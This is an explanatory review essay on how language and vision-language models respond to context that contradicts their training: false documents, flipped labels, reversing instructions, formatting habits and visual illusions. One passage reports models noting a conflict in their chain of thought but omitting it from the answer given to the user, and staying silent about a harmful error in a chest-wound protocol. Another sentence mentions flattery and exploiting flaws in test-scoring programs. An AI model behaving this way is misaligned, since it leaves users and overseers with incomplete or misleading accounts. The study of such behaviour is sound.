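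The number of passages also matters. Xie and colleagues found that each additional passage supporting an answer generally made the model more likely to give that answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models relied on memorised answers relatively rarely, and Jeripity Venkata puts the figure from that paper at under 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages. Agreement among many documents is good evidence if they are independent, but not if they copy the same mistake, and it is impossible to distinguish these cases just by counting documents.

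### Well-known facts are harder to override

PopQA includes the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person, place or work in each question, which roughly indicate how well known the fact is. Jeripity Venkata divided the 450 questions into three equal groups by page views. In the commitment set-up, Llama followed the false sentence on 84.6% of the most obscure questions and 53.8% of the most popular. The rate fell from 95.3% to 71.7% for Claude and from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5, but barely changed for Gemini.

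The study also fits a logistic regression to each model's answers:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log(v+1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model switches to the false answer and $v$ is the number of page views. The estimates of $\beta$ lie between $-0.38$ and $-0.50$. Claude's is $-0.39$, which means (taking the logarithm as natural) that ten times as many views multiply the odds of switching by $10^{-0.39}$, or about 0.41. If Claude had a 90% chance of switching on one question, it would have about a 79% chance on a question with ten times the views.

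When models saw only the contradicting document, Llama was the only one to show this effect clearly. Xie and colleagues also found it in much older models that saw competing passages. When GPT-4 saw one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept about 80% of its answers to the most popular questions.

Popular facts presumably appear more often in training text, so the model has more evidence for its answers about them. A person who has read something hundreds of times should also want more than one contradicting sentence before changing their mind. The model's greater resistance to revising its answers about popular facts is therefore roughly what one would expect if its answers were belief-like.

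The models' limited knowledge explains part of this effect. The five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so many of the false sentences replaced an answer that was already wrong. Those answers may have been little more than guesses, and giving up a guess is not much of a revision. In the reminder set-up, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the main regressions don't control for whether the original answer was correct.

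### Do the results hold up?

*Three Regimes* is a preprint by a single author, and some of its false answers are absurd. One names an Assyrian king from around 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another names a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*. Such answers may explain some of Llama's resistance. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone document, Llama's popularity effect in the commitment set-up weakened but did not disappear.

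The percentages in the own-knowledge row also appear to leave out replies that matched neither answer. If so, the range over all 100 questions is about 5% to 63% instead of 6% to 71%, and roughly half of Gemini's replies matched neither. The paper contains some errors. For example, its text gives 94.6% as the share of popular questions on which GPT-5.5 followed the document in the commitment set-up, but its table gives 71.0%. Most of the questions concern films, books and other works whose details don't change, so the results are a poor guide to a fact like a country's capital.

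Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoid two of these problems. They test five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and keep only questions that every model answers correctly at least 80% of the time without help. They choose plausible false answers and have a model expand each into a short encyclopedia-style article with references. The sample is small, with at most 150 questions before filtering.

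Most answers still followed the document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their trained answers more often than the others did, and the models followed the new articles more often than passages from existing tests, including one built on Xie and colleagues' data. The exception was FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict common knowledge outright, where no more than half of the answers followed the document. Apparently, a coherent passage can still fail to change an answer if its claim is too far-fetched. Xie and colleagues had seen hints of this in the few answers their models kept, such as that snow is white.

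An instruction may also have less effect when the contradicting document is plausible. According to Jeripity Venkata, *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible document contradicted it. GPT-5.5 did far better in the own-knowledge row above, but the opposing answers there were random. An instruction to ignore the document is probably easier to follow when the document is obviously wrong.

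### Reading a document or accepting it

Suppose someone says, "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Bata. What is the capital of Equatorial Guinea?" Most people would answer "Bata" without changing their minds about Equatorial Guinea, because the question sounds like a comprehension exercise. The document-alone prompt has the same form, so we can't tell from its 99.1% result whether Claude accepted the sentence or just repeated it.

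One of Xie and colleagues' control trials suggests that models do sometimes treat the task as comprehension. ChatGPT received a single passage that had nothing to do with the question, and an instruction to answer according to the given information. It chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its trained answer only 9.8% of the time, even though these were questions it had answered firmly before. This is a sensible response if the question is what the passage says. (Llama2-7B has no such excuse. It picked an answer taken from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time.)

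But the comprehension interpretation doesn't fit all the results. Xie and colleagues showed models only false passages and asked them to answer according to the information "and your knowledge", yet the models still followed the passages almost every time. Luo and colleagues also didn't tell models which source to use in their multiple-choice prompt.

The own-knowledge row shows that the trained answer often remains available while the false sentence is in the context. The prompt tells the model not to use the document, so this result doesn't show that the model disbelieves the sentence. A model that follows instructions well could produce both of the last two rows of the table without any view on who directed the film. *DisentQA* (2022) proposes a cleaner approach, in which the model gives separate answers from the document and from its training. This still wouldn't show which answer the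 model would rely on if it had to choose.

In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. Every model was much more likely to keep its trained answer when it mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) mentioned it more often in their chain of thought than in the explanation meant for the user. Their replies can therefore repeat the document and omit a conflict that appears in the chain of thought.

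Luo and colleagues also set tasks in which simply relaying a document's contents would be a poor response. In one, a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest, and supplies an article that recommends draining the wrong part of the chest. The user clearly wants a protocol that works, so a model that recognises the error should mention it. Across such tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models rated the plausibility themselves, so the ratings may not reflect what would fool a doctor. We can't easily excuse the models' silence in these tasks by saying they were only asked to show comprehension. Either they didn't notice the errors, or they noticed them and completed the tasks without saying so.

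## Can examples and instructions override habits built by training?

From many examples in training, a language model learns to associate the word "positive" with friendly reviews and "negative" with hostile ones. Reversing that habit is a bigger change than replacing one capital city with another, because it affects every review the model might be given. Researchers have tried to override such habits with both worked examples and direct instructions.

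### Swapping "positive" and "negative"

The usual experiment with examples is the flipped-label test. The experimenter takes reviews with known labels, swaps the labels, and adds one review that has no label:

```
A warm, funny delight. = negative
Two hours I want back. = positive
The best cast of the year. = negative
Dull from start to finish. =
```

The model supplies the next word, which is the label for the last review. That review is hostile, so the model's habit is to answer "negative", but the first three lines label hostile reviews "positive". The experimenter repeats this with many reviews and often scores the answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples. A model that gets 90% right with normal examples should get about 10% if it reverses every answer. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because the model could be guessing or following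 the examples on half of the reviews.

The examples are evidence of how someone is using two words. They give no reason to think the dull film was good, so a model can answer "positive" without changing its assessment of the film. The test therefore shows whether context can change a trained convention, but not whether it can change a belief.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this on five families of models, with 16 examples of each label. When they flipped every label in the examples, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%. The researchers conclude that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges as models get larger.

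That conclusion is partly circular. The researchers class all the GPT-3 models as small because none of them flipped, even though one has about 175 billion weights. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size. Their accuracy fell as low as 31%.

The same experiments tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that had undergone instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Its accuracy never fell below chance, even when every label was flipped. But it did better than PaLM when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", by 9.6% for the models with 8 billion weights. The extra training had apparently made the model better at learning a new labelling and worse at reversing a familiar one. Not all such training has this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI also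 trained to follow instructions.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave Llama and Falcon models as many examples with flipped labels as would fit in the context. Even the smaller models learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance, which contradicts the claim that small models ignore them. But the models remained less certain about flipped labels than about normal ones, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The researchers conclude that preferences from training have a lasting effect that examples can't overcome.

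This result is easy to overstate, because a model that gives "positive" a probability of 70% instead of 95% has still flipped its answer. Those models also had short contexts by current standards, and the authors could only infer from the levelling-off that more examples wouldn't have helped. Still, the models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" equally well whichever way they were assigned, and faster than they learned flipped labels, so the familiar meanings do seem to have interfered. Bigelow and colleagues, who model examples as accumulating evidence, similarly needed many more examples to flip labels than to give a model a new persona.

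Further training can remove some of this resistance. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out what each symbol meant from the examples. None of the training examples had flipped labels, yet accuracy on flipped labels (this time scored so that following the examples counts as correct) rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for 62 billion and 34.0 for 540 billion.

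Wei, Hou and colleagues say that symbol tuning restores an ability that instruction tuning had removed. "Restores" is fair, because the symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM or better. But the original PaLM had scored low, and average accuracy after symbol tuning was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models clearly flipped their answers on some tasks.

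### A rate that could only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tests eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks and finds a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. It presents this as evidence that small models cannot redefine what a label means.

The rate would have been zero for any model. If $y$ is the true label, $\phi(y)$ the flipped label and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, the paper defines the rate as

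$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y} = \phi(y)\big)$$

Every label is flipped, so $\phi(y)$ always differs from $y$, and no answer can equal both. If the true label is "positive", the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". A model would therefore score zero whether it flipped every label, flipped none or answered at random. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the study replaces each label with the next one in a cycle. The abstract describes the rate as "correctness under flipped semantics", but that phrase fits the share of answers that match the flipped labels, which the paper reports separately and which is well above zero.

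On a set of short film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with no examples. With one, two, four and eight examples with flipped labels, its accuracy against the true labels was 86.6%, 76.4%, 68.6% and 47.4%. It therefore gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time with eight examples, whereas a perfect flip would have lowered accuracy to about 7%. Accuracy was still falling steeply at eight examples, and Wei, Wei and colleagues had used four times as many. The same model without instruction tuning fell to 37.4%, which fits the earlier finding about Flan-PaLM. Google's Gemma-3-4B stayed at 81.6%.

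The results on news topics are better evidence for Krishna Kumar's conclusion. In that test, the examples label world news as sport, sport as business, and so on. Eight examples disrupted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's old labelling without teaching it the new one. The model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated one 20.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The remaining 35% of answers matched neither.

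Each prompt also tells the model to classify the sentiment or topic, then gives examples that don't follow that instruction. A model that ignores the examples is therefore following the instruction. The study shows that eight flipped examples don't reliably reverse a labelling in models of this size, at least when the instruction contradicts them. It doesn't show whether a different prompt could.

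Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found a more favourable result in even smaller models, with about 1 billion weights. All of them scored better on flipped labels when they received examples, including models that replace attention with a running summary of the text. But this improvement is relative to the score without examples, when a model's habit will usually produce the wrong answer by the flipped standard. A model can therefore improve a lot and still do no better than chance.

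Small models can also follow examples too readily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked models to identify an animal from a description after eight examples, all labelled "cat". When the description was of a dog, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got 0% right, compared with 86% after a balanced set of examples. When one of the eight examples was labelled "dog", it got 42% right. In another model, the middle layers favoured the correct answer before later layers replaced it.

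When the examples used a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "vex" and "orb", four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu argues that a rational learner would treat such labels as uninformative and go back to "dog". That seems too strict, because if eight lines in a row end in a nonsense word, the ninth probably will too. The result still shows that examples easily change the set of words a small model chooses from, though they are much less effective at changing which word goes with which input.

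### Telling the model to do the task differently

An instruction can state the new rule outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 altered versions of three familiar tasks. The model had to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

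A model that can't do the task will also fail to give the usual answer, and could look obedient. To reduce this problem, they count only the questions that the model gets right under the normal instruction:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly under both instructions}}{\text{questions answered correctly under the normal instruction}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly when asked for the right answer, but still gives the right answer to 60 of them when told to choose a wrong option. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. The table shows results for one dataset from each task, as percentages averaged over the three wordings.

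| Model size (billions of weights) | Science questions: normal accuracy | Science questions: failure rate | Film reviews: normal accuracy | Film reviews: failure rate | Arithmetic: normal accuracy | Arithmetic: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 65.0 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 27.0 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 36.1 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 71.3 | 25.2 |
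| 9 | 94.5 | 20.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 80.7 | 4.2 |
| 27 | 97.5 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 93.6 | 5.6 |

The smallest model classifies film reviews almost as well as the larger ones, but it hardly ever reverses its answer when told to. The largest model usually does. Larger models don't always do better, however. On a different set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% for the 27-billion-parameter one.

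A model can have a low failure rate without following the instruction correctly. In the arithmetic task, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, so a model that tries to double 14 and writes 31 is scored as successful. This may explain why the 2-billion model seems to follow instructions so much better in arithmetic than in the other tasks. The film review task has only two possible answers, so the 9-billion model's 49.9% is about what random guessing would give.

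The study also turned off the models' chain of thought, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks it took the answer from the model's first token. So the model had to find the right answer and reverse it before writing anything. These results may underestimate what the same models can do when they can write out their reasoning before answering.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, includes larger models and longer answers. Its 1,012 requests go against the conventions of training. For example, a model may be told to write code without comments, give advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answer a simple question incorrectly. A second model grades the replies. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-5 scored 73.7%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 30.4%. Newer models have since replaced these, but in 2025 even leading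 models often failed to follow unusual instructions.

Models that write a chain of thought generally did better. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2%, compared with 40.3% for the non-thinking version. But the thinking version did much worse on "question correction" (5.9% against 34.8%) and slightly worse on code without comments. The two versions probably also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking.

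### Dashes that outlast the instruction

In the tests so far, models were told to do something odd. Users more often want a model to stop doing something, such as filling its prose with dashes. An experimenter needs to measure a habit with and without the instruction to find out how much the instruction reduces it.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested whether an instruction could override formatting habits in twelve models, which wrote essays on ten everyday topics. Half of the prompts only asked for an essay. The other half also told the model to write flowing prose with no headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. Eleven of the models stopped using these features completely, and the twelfth nearly did. But em dashes fell only from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1, while in GPT-5.4 they fell from 1.43 to 0.29.

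GPT-4.1 followed the instruction by removing what it named, but kept using dashes, a related habit that the instruction didn't mention. Freeburg thinks the dashes come from the same source as the headings and lists, the heavily formatted web text in the training data. That is plausible but hard to establish from counts of punctuation. The drop in GPT-5.4's dash use is also less certain than it looks, because each model wrote only about 10,000 words per condition, so the count fell from roughly 14 dashes to 3.

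A further condition banned em dashes explicitly, and some models still used them. This is a clearer case of a habit surviving an instruction. Yet even here the habit varies a great deal between developers. Meta's Llama models produced no dashes in either of the first two conditions, although a version of Llama without instruction tuning produced a few. (The human essays that Freeburg counted averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, and the most dash-prone reached 17.12, so GPT-4.1's rate is high but not inhuman.)

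The same comparison would be worth making for flattery, or for exploiting flaws in the program that scores a test, because those habits matter more than punctuation. Measuring how often a model does these things only when it has been told to stop cannot show whether the instruction had any effect.

### Why might an instruction fail?

When a model keeps a habit it was told to drop, it may not have understood the instruction, or it may have understood but lack the skill to comply. A trained preference may also outweigh the instruction, or the instruction may lose its influence over a long context. The output can look the same in all four cases, so experimenters have to vary the conditions to tell them apart.

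If the problem is understanding, rewording the instruction should help. Farajidizaji and Raina tried three wordings with the 9-billion-parameter model on sentences from financial news, and its failure rate averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points between wordings. With a spread that large, the model must have failed on fewer than 10% of the sentences under one wording and on more than 80% under another. On Helton's account of ability, a single lucky success would not count, but reliable success under one clear wording suggests that the model has the ability and that something about the other wordings blocks it.

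An experimenter can check whether a model lacks a skill by testing that skill where no habit opposes it. The smaller models that Wei, Wei and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar". They were bad at learning any new labelling, so their failure to flip "positive" and "negative" may have had little to do with trained habit. The equivalent test for the doubling task would be to give the model the number and ask it only to double it.

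When a model has the skill for a task and still fails, a competing preference is the best explanation. Flan-PaLM is an example, since it learned meaningless labels better than PaLM but reversed familiar ones less often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B may be another. In *Inverse IFEval*, it scored 71.7% on requests for unconventional formatting but only 32.6% on requests for deliberately incorrect answers, even though getting a simple question wrong takes little skill. Perhaps training had made the model less likely to state falsehoods, which is not obviously something to fix. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored exactly 0% on the same type of request, although its predecessor scored 33%, but a result that extreme could also come from a quirk of the set-up.

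If an instruction's influence fades with distance, the model should follow it near the beginning of a long reply and lapse towards the end, and repeating the instruction should help. Position also matters for examples. When Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through the examples, or the other way round, the models favoured the later labelling, even after equal numbers of each. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but stopped helping as the examples accumulated. The statement's influence may have faded, or the examples may have made it redundant.

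Long requests needn't cause lapses. In *Inverse IFEval*, the requests that change an instruction partway through are nearly four times as long as those of any other type, yet o3 scored 84.6% on them, well above its average. However, even these requests are much shorter than the documents and conversations that current models can process.

### Training makes a model open to instruction

Before instruction tuning, a model has learned only to continue text. Given a request, it might continue with an answer or with a second request, as in a list of exam questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. An instruction can therefore override a trained habit only because following instructions is also a trained habit.

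Training can finely adjust how much examples override a model's habits, as Flan-PaLM shows. Instruction tuning made the model better at using examples with meaningless labels but less likely to follow examples that reversed familiar labels. Symbol tuning then undid much of that decline. In the toy network from earlier, each round of training changed $w_c$, the weight given to a statement in the context, differently for different kinds of statement.

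Training can also teach a model to use one particular instruction. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma-2 was fine-tuned on a yes-or-no task with all the answers flipped. The model did significantly better when every training example and test question began with a warning that yes meant no and no meant yes. The warning added no information that the model couldn't have worked out from the flipped answers, but it gave the model a cue to associate with the reversal during training.

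This makes it harder to treat resistance as a sign of architecture. Two models could contain the same information about films, yet a prompt could reverse the labels of only one, because only its developer used symbol tuning. By Helton's standard, symbol tuning may have given that model an ability that the other lacks.

If a model returns the opposite sentiment when told to, it can follow instructions, but this doesn't make its output belief-like. Nor does a refusal show that the model ignores evidence. Training could easily make a model more responsive to instructions without making it more responsive to evidence. It could even make the model less responsive to evidence if it rewarded accepting whatever the user said.

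Greater openness can also weaken some of a model's other abilities. Symbol tuning lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM from 63.9% to 57.6% on ordinary tasks with clear instructions and natural labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model may have overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The larger versions improved slightly on the same tasks.

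## Which answers persist after the model has been told the truth?

Researchers can apply Pylyshyn's criterion almost directly to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. They tell the model the truth about an illusion and check whether the illusion persists. In a typical design, a network called a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model then processes these lists together with the question.

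A model may keep its answer after being told the truth for several reasons. The encoder may have missed the relevant detail, or the detail may be present in the activations but have too little influence on the answer. The answer may also describe how something looks rather than how it is. For example, someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and knows they are equal can still correctly say that one looks longer.

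### Twenty-five illusions and eight ways of asking

Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions, with varied colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion has three versions, with four drawings per version. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version swaps the parts that cause it, such as the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines. The control leaves those parts out, so two equal lines also look equal.

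The model gets a question about every image at eight rungs of an "instruction ladder". For the Müller-Lyer figure, the rungs run roughly as follows:

| Rung | Text that goes with the image |
|---|---|
| −1, false fact | The bottom line is slightly longer (the wrong one for this illusion). Even so, which line looks longer? |
| 0, neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| 1, warning | Don't be fooled by appearances. Which line looks longer? |
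| 2, physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| 3, illusion | This is an illusion. Which line looks longer? |
| 4, kind | This is an illusion of length. Which line looks longer? |
| 5, name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Which line looks longer? |
| 6, truth | The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer? |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (a chain of thought) off and on. Watanabe used three wordings of each rung and ran each one 16 times, which made 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 calls for each of the four settings and 460,800 answers in total. Each answer was one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same".

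A model that simply prefers the word "top" will seem to have the illusion whenever the top line is the one that looks longer to people. The reversed images expose this. For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe pools the normal and reversed images and calculates

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

where $n_{\text{ill}}$ counts the answers that name the illusion's side and $n_{\text{other}}$ those that name the other side. Suppose the illusion favours the top line in 100 normal images and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. A model that answers "top" 70 times in each set, and "same" otherwise, has named each side of the illusion 70 times, so $D = 70/140 = 0.5$ and there is no sign of an illusion. Another model answers "top" 60 times and "bottom" 10 times on the normal images, then "bottom" 50 times and "top" 20 times on the reversed ones. Its $D$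 is $(60+50)/140$, or about 0.79, so its answers mostly follow the fins.

The other 12 illusions use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. Watanabe scores these by taking the share of illusion answers on the illusion images and subtracting the share on the control images. A model that answers "yes, it moves" equally often on both sets of images scores zero.

### What the truth changed

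The table shows the share of illusion answers at rungs 2 and 6, then two measures of whether the answers at rung 6 depended on the picture. An effect counts as "stimulus-driven" if the 95% confidence interval for its measure lies above the no-illusion value.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after the truth | Average $D$ after the truth | Stimulus-driven illusions after the truth (of 25) |
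|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 |

The models almost never gave the illusion answer when asked about the physical fact, but usually gave it when asked about appearance. Telling them the kind of illusion, its name or the true answer didn't change this pattern, but the warning at rung 1 reduced the illusion answers, especially with thinking on, perhaps because the models treated it as a request for the facts.

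The raw percentages can mislead. For example, Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but the fins barely affected which side it chose. The question "even so, which line looks longer?" implies that one does, which probably pushes a model to pick a side.

Sonnet's answers depended on the picture for some illusions but not all. Its $D$ was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer lines and for the Ebbinghaus figure, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. Its $D$ was about 0.5 for the Ponzo figure, in which two equal bars lie across converging lines. The Ponzo illusion is famous too, so fame alone doesn't explain the difference.

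The false fact at rung −1 had little effect on the illusion images, where $D$ was between 0.81 and 0.87. But on the control images, 84% of Sonnet's answers that named a side chose the line it had just been told was longer. The illusion figure apparently outweighed a kind of statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow.

### Is the persistent answer a mistake?

The question at rung 6 is how the lines look, and one does look longer to most people, so "same" would be the stranger answer. The models also got the physical fact right at rung 2, before anyone had stated it. Stating it by rung 6 therefore added little to what they could already report, and their persistence doesn't show that they rejected it.

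It does resemble the human case, but Watanabe points out that the models may equally have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't separate these explanations. $D$ doesn't separate them either. Reversing the fins controls for a preference for "top" and for a model that only recognises the figure's general shape, but not for a model that detects which line has the outward fins and applies the textbook rule that this line looks longer.

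Recall better explains the models' answers to some of the yes-or-no figures. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral because of twisted strands, and the models also called it a spiral when Watanabe removed the twist. They reported movement or shimmering in at least 94% of calls for the controls of two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. Sonnet reported the triangle more often in the controls, where the notches face outwards, than in the illusion.

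A fifth figure, the rotating snakes, belongs on this list only for Haiku. Both models said that the control rotated, but on the illusion images Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people would be expected to see, while Haiku always favoured the same one. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its "typical" answer before the models gave their own. That is hard to reconcile with a simple report of what the image looks like. (Watanabe tested no people, so the expected human answers come from earlier literature.)

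The correct answers about the physical fact could also be recall, since anyone who has read about the Müller-Lyer figure knows that the lines are equal. Watanabe tested whether the models could detect a real 10% difference in length, but only in control images without the fins. The models chose the correct side in 77% to 100% of calls, depending on the setting. A harder test would keep the fins and make the lines unequal, so that the textbook answer is false.

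### Familiar pictures with an altered detail

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran this harder test with 27 illusions and 15 older models. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?". GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on altered ones, in which the well-known answer was wrong. When the researchers removed the parts that cause the illusion, the same alterations lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%. They compare the two drops:

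$$R = \frac{91.7 - 4.5}{96.6 - 52.2} \approx 1.97$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the familiar figure makes the change harder to report. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, so the illusion added little difficulty. A low ratio can be misleading if the model also did poorly on the original illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a ratio of 0.13, but it got only 22.4% of the originals right, so its score couldn't fall much further. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell as the alterations grew stronger, which is strange because a larger difference should be easier to see.

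The same pattern appears outside illusions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five models pictures such as a three-legged chicken, a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered set, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. The accuracy figure includes questions about unaltered illusions, and without the illusion task it is about 11%. The models got only 2.1% right on animals, while people who saw each altered animal for two seconds got 93.8% right. GPT-5, tested later, got 30.7% right overall but only 4.8% on animals.

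More recent models do better on a different set of pictures. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is ordinary and the other has an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. They gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with something removed, but only 22% to 36% of those with something added.

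High accuracy on ordinary images is poor evidence that a model is using the image to answer. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, well below the open-weight Gemma-4-31B.

These researchers use only the image as evidence against the familiar answer, whereas Watanabe states the true answer in words. If someone wrote "this chicken has three legs" above the question, most models would probably answer "three", as they did with the single false sentences about film directors. That would show only that the models can use written evidence, which isn't in doubt.

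### Did the model miss the change or fail to use it?

If the encoder fails to detect the fifth leg, the model has received no evidence it could have used, like Helton's reader who knows no Mandarin. A wrong answer counts as resistance to evidence only if the encoder detected the leg and the model failed to use that information.

Some of the errors look like failures to see. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two but 20% when it was seven or more, so the models may often have miscounted. Vo and colleagues found that models did much worse on car badges than on shoe logos, probably because badges take up little of the picture. In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 10.7% on altered controls, where no familiar illusion could have misled it. For nearly half the images, it also gave the same answer whether the question was "same?" or "different?",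 so it may not have understood the questions.

Vo and colleagues showed OpenAI's o4-mini one normal animal and one with an extra leg, both correctly labelled, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of familiar answers fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so the model usually replaced the familiar answer with another wrong one. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% accuracy with the same help, though a model could do well by answering "five" for every mammal, because the example with the extra leg had five.

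There is also evidence that models encode details that they fail to use in their answers. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model was 49.7% accurate, about chance, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. A probe on the last layer of the language model was still 89.1% accurate, so the information had apparently passed through the whole network without determining the answer. However, an image generator had added the extra legs, so the probes may partly have learned to detect traces of editing.

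Alzahrani and colleagues tried to get models to use more of what was already in the picture. Each method recovered a few points of accuracy on the altered images:

- An instruction that some images were digitally altered, and that the model should count only what it actually saw, added 4.3 points.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points.
- Turning on thinking added 3.8 points in the four models they tested.
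- Increasing attention to the relevant parts added 3.3 points in the 14 open-weight models.

Blurring and extra attention added no new information, so the models must already have had some usable evidence. But no method closed more than about a tenth of the 42.1-point gap between ordinary and altered images. The attention result is also a best case, because the researchers chose the most successful of 12 settings for each model. Vo and colleagues got a much larger gain by removing the background, raising average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. Seeing a shoe or a car seems to make the models recall the usual logo more than seeing an isolated logo does.

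Telling a model to look carefully can change its answers substantially without showing that it looked. When Sun and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions rose by 64.0 points for the altered figures but fell by 84.3 points for the originals. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 has the visual ability when its memory of the illusion doesn't interfere. But a model that just switched from answering "same" to "different" would produce the same pattern. A similar instruction from Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy on their altered set by only 1.9 points.

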